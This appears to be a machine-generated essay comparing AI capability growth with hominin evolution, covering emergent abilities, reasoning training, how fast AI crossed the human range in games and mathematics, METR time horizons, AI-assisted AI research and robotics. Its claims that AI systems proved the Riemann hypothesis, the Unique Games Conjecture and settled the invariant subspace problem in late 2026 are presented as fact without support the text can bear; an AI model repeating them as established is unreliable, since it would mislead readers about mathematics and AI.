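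Language models learn grammar and facts differently. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, tracked performance on 100 grammar tests and a set of factual questions during pretraining. Accuracy on the factual questions rose and fell by several percentage points between checkpoints, while loss fell smoothly. The smallest models stayed far behind on facts regardless of how much text they were trained on, and a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. Developers normally fix a network's size before training, whereas hominin brains tripled in size as they evolved. Some abilities that would have needed a larger brain in evolution may therefore require training a new, larger network.

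Models also keep learning facts late into pretraining, rather than improving only at reasoning. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 16,000 test questions by how consistently models trained on web pages from different years predicted the question and its answer. One stable item was about force as the cause of a change in speed, and one variable item was about a meteoroid becoming a meteorite when it hits the ground. Early in training, models did about equally well on both kinds. Later they improved faster on the variable items and finished 7.3 points higher on them, though the gap shrank to 1.4 points when Su and colleagues controlled more fully for difficulty. The result was clearest on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

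Models may become less able to learn new abilities as training continues. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this decline and compares it to the loss of flexibility in ageing brains.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The best-known evidence for a late burst comes from comparing models of different sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their test for abilities that a model shows after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The model must perform no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and then do much better. According to the review of developmental interpretability, Wei and colleagues documented more than 100 such abilities. The ability to do arithmetic after seeing a few examples appeared at about 2.3 × 10^22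 FLOP, in models with 13 billion parameters.

These jumps look a lot like Yudkowsky and Soares's account of hominins, in which more of the same hardware crosses a threshold and produces something new. But in 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, can jump even while the probability of each correct word rises smoothly.

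Suppose, for example, that a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves its error rate per step. If the errors are independent, a model with a 10 per cent error rate per step solves 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of such problems.

| Units of compute | Errors per step | Ten-step problems solved | Hundred-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
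| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |

Nothing unusual happens to the model anywhere in the table, but someone who tested it only on hundred-step problems would see almost no ability over a thousandfold increase in compute, followed by a sharp rise. A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale. If a test reports only whether the score is above some level, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at that level.

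Charts of emergent abilities usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, which makes late progress look faster than it is. The evolutionary claim is about ordinary years, so the fair comparison is with compute on a linear scale. In the table, the rise from 0.6 to 28 per cent on hundred-step problems takes up only the last two rows, but those rows account for 99 per cent of the compute.

The jumps still matter if Schaeffer's argument is right, because a smooth fall in errors can bring a sudden rise in usefulness. A proof with one wrong step is not a proof, and a program that crashes on its last line is of little use. The same arithmetic applies to people copying a skill with 20 steps. Something like this may have happened to hominins, whose brains grew gradually while their technology eventually began to advance rapidly. But it would happen to any learner that attempts long tasks, whether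 or not its basic abilities took a long time to develop.

Later work has also challenged the explanation for the jumps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models simply get better at using examples in a prompt and, after extra training, at following instructions. Both improvements are predictable, and together they make many new tasks possible at once. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal to define emergence by pretraining loss rather than model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models of any size have it only when their loss is below a certain level. The paper also concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task.

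Some sudden changes seem to happen within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in models far smaller than those in which people first noticed emergent abilities. Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that a loss curve can look smooth even when the model makes many abrupt gains. In one theory, a model learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly, and the average looks smooth because it learns them at different times. If this is right, models learn both simple and complex skills suddenly, so suddenness can't explain why complex ones would come faster.

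Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", more closely resembles a long wait followed by quick success. Researchers first described it in small networks that learned arithmetic from examples. A network memorised its examples early but failed on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it fairly suddenly began to get new ones right. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in how small language models learn grammar, by testing whether they score an acceptable sentence higher than an unacceptable one. In grokking, though, the network trains throughout on the task it eventually masters, rather than learning a basic skill slowly and then a complex one quickly.

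### Reasoning training

The closest parallel to the evolutionary timeline comes after pretraining. Developers give the pretrained base model problems whose answers a computer can check, and use reinforcement learning to reward written-out reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training costs of its model R1 in 2025. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The additional training for R1, including an experimental version called R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5 per cent of the total. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, pretraining cost $5.3 million and the additional training cost $294,000. These figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent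 with one attempt per problem.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used even less training in *s1* (2025). They started with a model that Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion fragments of text, and trained it further on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems before this further training and 15 after it.

If we see pretraining as the slow acquisition of basic skills, these results look much like an ape becoming a mathematician after a brief further stage of evolution. The same happened at other companies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL produced all the gains over 18 months. Radar Digital reports figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan,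 for three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss.

However, the slow stage also involved complex cognition, because the base model learned from human text, which contains many examples of it. Alibaba's model could already solve a quarter of the AIME problems before its 26 minutes of extra training. Google's Gemini, itself a reasoning model, wrote the 1,000 solutions used in that training, so Alibaba's model had a capable teacher.

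Some of the improvement also comes from the extra time models spend on each problem once they learn to reason at length. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this has probably sped up AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a faster trend on three of four measures. But those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although a general leap in cognition should have appeared there too.

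### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The parallel would be even weaker if RL only brought out what models had already learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct, a measure called pass@*k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

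A hypothetical base model solves one problem 5 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, so it averages 3 per cent on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 per cent. If RL raises the first success rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, the model's single-attempt average rises to 45 per cent, but its average can never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts it makes.

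Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The base models' correct answers to the hardest competition problems were often long and included self-checking, which many people had assumed came from RL.

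Lucky guesses could produce the same result, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one correct argument for 24. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the results in programming, where the answer has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, unlike RL, can give a model new ways of reasoning. The 1,000 examples from Gemini may therefore have added new ways of reasoning, as well as bringing out abilities the model already had.

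If Yue and colleagues are right, models learn most of their reasoning ability during pretraining, which is long and expensive, and RL makes them use it more reliably. Similarly, people had brains capable of mathematics long before anyone wrote any down. In both cases, how short the final period was doesn't show how hard the ability was to develop.

Critics reply that the RL in these experiments was too limited to show what the method can do. The models were small by commercial standards, and one of the programming models had trained for only 832 steps. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer in *ProRL* (2025) and reported that it could solve some problems that its base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can exceed its base model's abilities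 if developers arrange the training problems in a suitable order. AlphaZero learned chess entirely through RL, so the method can create new abilities in a game where every result is clear.

The two sides also disagree partly about a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that typing at random would eventually produce any correct solution. A base model that finds a proof once in a billion attempts barely has the ability, and training that makes it succeed half the time has added something. Success on a long proof depends mostly on how reliable each step is, as the hundred-step problems show. RL probably did mostly sharpen existing abilities in the small experiments of 2025, but this is much less certain for the far larger amounts of RL that companies have used since.

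### The growing cost of reinforcement learning

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that companies spent little on RL compared with pretraining. By late 2026 this had reversed, according to SemiAnalysis figures shown in Lambert's (2026) *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute, while RL and other post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

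Post-training's share of the compute used for pretraining and post-training combined rose from about 7 per cent to about 89 per cent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and they cover everything the companies do, including experiments, so they don't describe a typical training run. There is less information about individual models. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says that Cursor used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

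Part of the reason is that RL provides feedback so rarely. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on its prediction after every fragment of text, but in RL it may have to finish a whole task first. Lambert gives figures from Microsoft, where the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 exchanges. Such an attempt can end in a single reward. A stage that uses most of the compute may therefore provide well under half of the feedback, so these shares show how much compute it takes to train reasoning, not how much of a model's knowledge comes from RL.

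Companies accept the cost because the returns have been good. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training because additional compute helped more there than in pretraining. But post-training has diminishing returns too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of letting a model do 100 times more computation when it answers, though Epoch AI considers the data behind this thin. If Ord is even roughly right, the early gains from RL take little compute and the later ones take far more. DeepSeek's 5 per cent would then reflect only the early gains, and would be a poor guide to how much compute it takes to improve reasoning much further.

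## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross the whole human range in about a month. His prediction was about a future general intelligence, but there are decades of records for particular tasks. These records can show short crossings and jumps, which are easy to confuse. A crossing is short if little time passes between the first program at beginner level and the first one better than the best human. A jump is a single step that makes as much progress as many years of the earlier trend.

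AI can cross a narrow range in a year or two through steady progress, and a crossing that takes decades can still include a jump by one program. Under the hominin argument, small additions bring very large gains, so progress should come in jumps. A short crossing is weaker evidence for that argument than a jump is, since heavy spending can also produce a short crossing.

### Games and photographs

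AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists case studies of several tasks, including chess, Go, English draughts and the computer game StarCraft. The table gives the crossing times that AI Impacts found for these four and for ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
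| Go | Beginner (1987 or earlier) | Above the best human (2017) | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human (2012) | Trained human (2015) | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. That rating comes from a chart by Moravec, who gave no source for it. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and the best human 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player.

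On these figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range. Between 2006 and 2020 the top rating rose about 47 points a year, to 3,558. The early ratings are rough, but there is no sign that progress sped up or slowed down much as programs passed the best humans.

The time AI took to cross the human range in Go depends heavily on the endpoints chosen. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. She ends the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a newer version then won 89 of 100 games against that AlphaGo. By this count, the crossing took more than 30 years.

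In 2013 the best Go programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without one. Programs therefore took about three years to get from strong amateur level to beating a top professional. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours, in a single training run, to get from random play to beyond the version that beat Lee, but those hours only cover running a method that people had taken 30 years to find. Forecasts of takeoff are about calendar time, so the 30-year figure is the better guide as long as people have to find the methods.

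The short crossing in the table, ImageNet, is based on comparisons with very few people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. The trained human was the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories, and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with 15.3 per cent, and another network beat the trained human in 2015 with 4.5 per cent.

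AlexNet was also a jump, though a fairly small one. The winning error rate in the annual contest fell 2.4 points, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet cut it by another 10.5 points, a little over four years' progress at the earlier pace. This estimate is rough because the earlier pace is based on only two contests.

Progress was slow at different stages in these two histories. Image classifiers needed at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. Chess programs seem to have played like beginners as soon as they could play a full game, and then took half a century to pass through the human range. This is roughly what Moravec would have expected, since recognizing images is an old skill that everyone has mastered and chess is a recent one that few people have. The chess history is the opposite of what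 one would expect if machines always progressed quickly once they had the basics of a task.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts also looked for jumps outside AI in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken had the earlier trend continued. Ten events clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress at once on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

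Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case of a sudden jump in technology. They raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress. But the first bombs were so expensive that there was no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Whether a technology jumps can therefore depend on the measure used. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of earlier progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

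The investigation shows that large jumps happen. It is less useful for estimating how often they happen, because AI Impacts focused on cases people had suggested as likely jumps.

### People on the same scale as AI

A chess program can do only one thing, so its history says little about general-purpose models. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have a way to rank such models even if they never took the same tests. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score will be

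1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as if it were a model. It took their scores from published studies and used only tests of technical and scientific skill.

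| Group | Capability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

If the forecast is right, general-purpose AI will have taken about five years to get from the level of the average person to that of the top performers on these tests, a tenth of the time AI took in chess. The last part takes longest in the forecast because the top performers are as far above the domain experts as the experts are above the average person.

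However, most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. On one well-known set of competition problems, a single computer science student who scored 40 per cent represents all skilled generalists, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90 per cent represents all top performers. On a test of graduate-level science, two studies of domain experts found averages of 81 and 70 per cent. A reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, so AI can't really have passed them. The Lab agreed that its results apply only to closed-ended problems and don't mean that a model can do an expert's job.

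The Lab had removed eight of the 38 tests because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human came out above the domain experts. This happened because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and done very well, while skilled generalists had mostly taken very hard science tests. The method bases a test's difficulty on how AI models do, so the common-sense tests raised average people's ratings a lot. The experts would presumably have done just as well on those tests, but they had no scores on them. Filling in the missing scores with guesses moved most of the experts back above the average person, though the average person still came out too high.

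By about September 2026 the Lab had replaced the single scale with four, which let a test-taker be strong in one kind of skill and weak in another. The results differ a great deal between them:

| Scale | Where the best models stood | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | – |
| Work on long tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
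| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people | None |

The last row means little, because nobody had run those tests on a leading model since 2024. The first row also needs care. On the scientific scale, every model released since 2023 beats every human group, mainly because knowing many facts from across a field raises scores on the tests. Specialists with doctorates got 43 per cent on one chemistry test, while the best model got 81 per cent. On the single scale, AI passed the experts in 2025, so the change of method alone moved the date by about two years.

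The data are also too sparse to settle the matter, since only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score. To get a stable answer, the Lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that newer models tend to improve on older ones from the same family. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs reached a second solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, the best models are about to pass every human group on long tasks but are still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The order in which AI passes people therefore depends partly on which solution one picks.

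### The length of tasks

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which avoids the problem of ranking people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records their times. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This length indicates the difficulty of the task rather than how long the AI works on it, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

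The table combines figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) with two later estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the one for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
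| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it only a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours, about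 a working week.

The choice of tasks affects these numbers substantially. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, the estimate for GPT-4 dropped by a third or more, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Professionals had completed only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or longer, and METR estimated the times for the others. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The newer set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

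Equal ratios on this scale may not be equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Getting from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid growth in 2024 and early 2025 came from passing through the lower range, where longer tasks are only slightly harder. This can't explain the rise from one hour to twelve over the following year, because AI had already passed that range.

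A time horizon also doesn't show that AI has crossed the human range. METR compares AI with professionals who finished the task and leaves out failed human attempts. The comparison doesn't measure how far AI is from the best people in the field.

The tasks in the original set also had answers that a computer could check. The November update added some that need judgement. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below the required standard.

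Results from ordinary work are lower as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI to calculate the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time. This was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done as described, an objection Naam discusses. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap when Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capability index.

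### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI checked whether the faster growth since 2024 could merely reflect the choice of start date. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of its four measures of ability, and tested how well each curve predicted the next six months. On the three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that get steadily steeper predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

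The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, had only about a year of results from before the change, so it might have missed one.

Two of OpenAI's models indicate the size of the initial jump. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that scores on the index had previously risen by roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point gain would have taken a little under three years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. This jump is small by AI Impacts' standard, though it is still one of the clearest in the short history of general-purpose models.

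### From school problems to open problems

Mathematics is the best subject for tracking AI across the human range, because people have tested AI on it at every level. In 2021 OpenAI published a set of word problems for schoolchildren. OpenAI's best system solved about 55 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for educated adults. Two years later, GPT-4 solved 92 per cent.

On the harder competition problems, Google's Minerva overtook the computer science student in 2022, scoring 50 per cent to the student's 40. OpenAI's o1 overtook the Olympiad gold medallist in 2024, scoring about 95 per cent on a sample of 500 problems, compared with the medallist's 90. AI took a little over two years to cross the wide gap in mathematical ability between these two people.

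The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit, and won gold with 35 points. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks, as AFP described in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026).

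That is one more problem each year, with no sign of a jump. But an Olympiad score can't go above 42, and within a few months AI was proving things that no mathematician had been able to prove:

- **6 October.** OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that it uses a completely new construction.
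- **26 October.** OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) explains that it settles two other central conjectures as well.
- **20 November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude.
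- **2 December.** Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Computers have checked all four proofs line by line. The amount of human guidance varied. Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). An internal model found the argument for the invariant subspace problem and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). People had posed all four questions and recognised that they were important. That is a large part of a mathematician's work, and none of these tests measures it.

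AI therefore went from frequent mistakes on school problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about five years, the last 28 months of which followed an Olympiad silver medal. This is far quicker than in chess or Go, and is the best evidence so far that AI can cross the human range quickly in an important area of complex cognition. The best systems are now better than the best people at proving at least some theorems that someone else has stated.

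It is harder to say whether the last stage was a jump. A good student solves an Olympiad problem in an hour or two, while the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and no common scale covers both. A conjecture is either proved or not, so even a steady rise in ability would produce several sudden successes once it passed the necessary level. Scores on long problems also rise suddenly when a model's error rate per step falls smoothly.

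### Is AI speeding up its own development?

People did most of the research behind all these crossings. If AI takes over that research, later crossings could be much shorter. Bostrom uses this argument for a fast takeoff, and it doesn't depend on hominin evolution. By autumn 2026 there was some direct evidence about this argument.

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a version of Epoch AI's index. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence for this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up for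 capabilities in general at about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and AI agents were then too weak to have helped much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later. Another reader's analysis, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), found that METR's chart fits a jump when a larger family of models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Both explanations leave less of the speedup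 to attribute to AI doing research, though neither rules that out.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the twofold speed-up as good evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra researchers from helping at all, though the shortage could still become a problem later.

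The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is another possible sign. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that loss fell about seven times faster than before, but the earlier period was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once, which would mean that the delay caused the jump. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. That stage of training drove most of the progress in 2024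 and 2025.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded on 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. These figures show that AI is doing a growing share of the work, but not how much faster the research as a whole is going, because the tasks that agents can't do may be the ones that limit its pace.

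Google DeepMind's report for October, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI's help has so far kept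 the pace steady.

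## Which basic abilities AI still lacks

By late 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while one of the best home robots succeeded only about half the time at tidying a room, making a bed or folding a towel in an unfamiliar house. If basic abilities had to come first, AI should have been able to do these chores reliably before it could help with advanced mathematics. The significance of this order depends on why physical skills are behind. The table gives four explanations, and more than one can be true.

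| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The skills are hard because evolution refined them for so long | Progress stays slow even with plenty of data, money and good robot bodies |
| Robots have too little data to learn from | The same robot does much better with more data, and even very old skills give way once data is plentiful |
| Robot bodies are inadequate | Robots fail even when a person controls them, and do much better in simulation |
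| Companies have invested less | Skills improve soon after spending rises, however old they are |

### Chores in simulated homes

Short physical tasks are close to solved in simulation. The best success rate on RLBench, a set of 18 tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, rose from about 48 per cent in 2022 to 89.4 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that the winner of the RoboEval contest succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on 1,000 new starting arrangements per task.

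Long chores are much harder. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot with two arms has to do chores such as cooking a meal or clearing a table. The contest takes place entirely in a simulator, although Stanford HAI's summary calls these "real household tasks". The 2025 winner completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts. The 2026 contest had 100 chores instead of 50 and a stricter time limit. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the second-placed team, He, Ye and colleagues, nevertheless reports completing 41.2 per cent.

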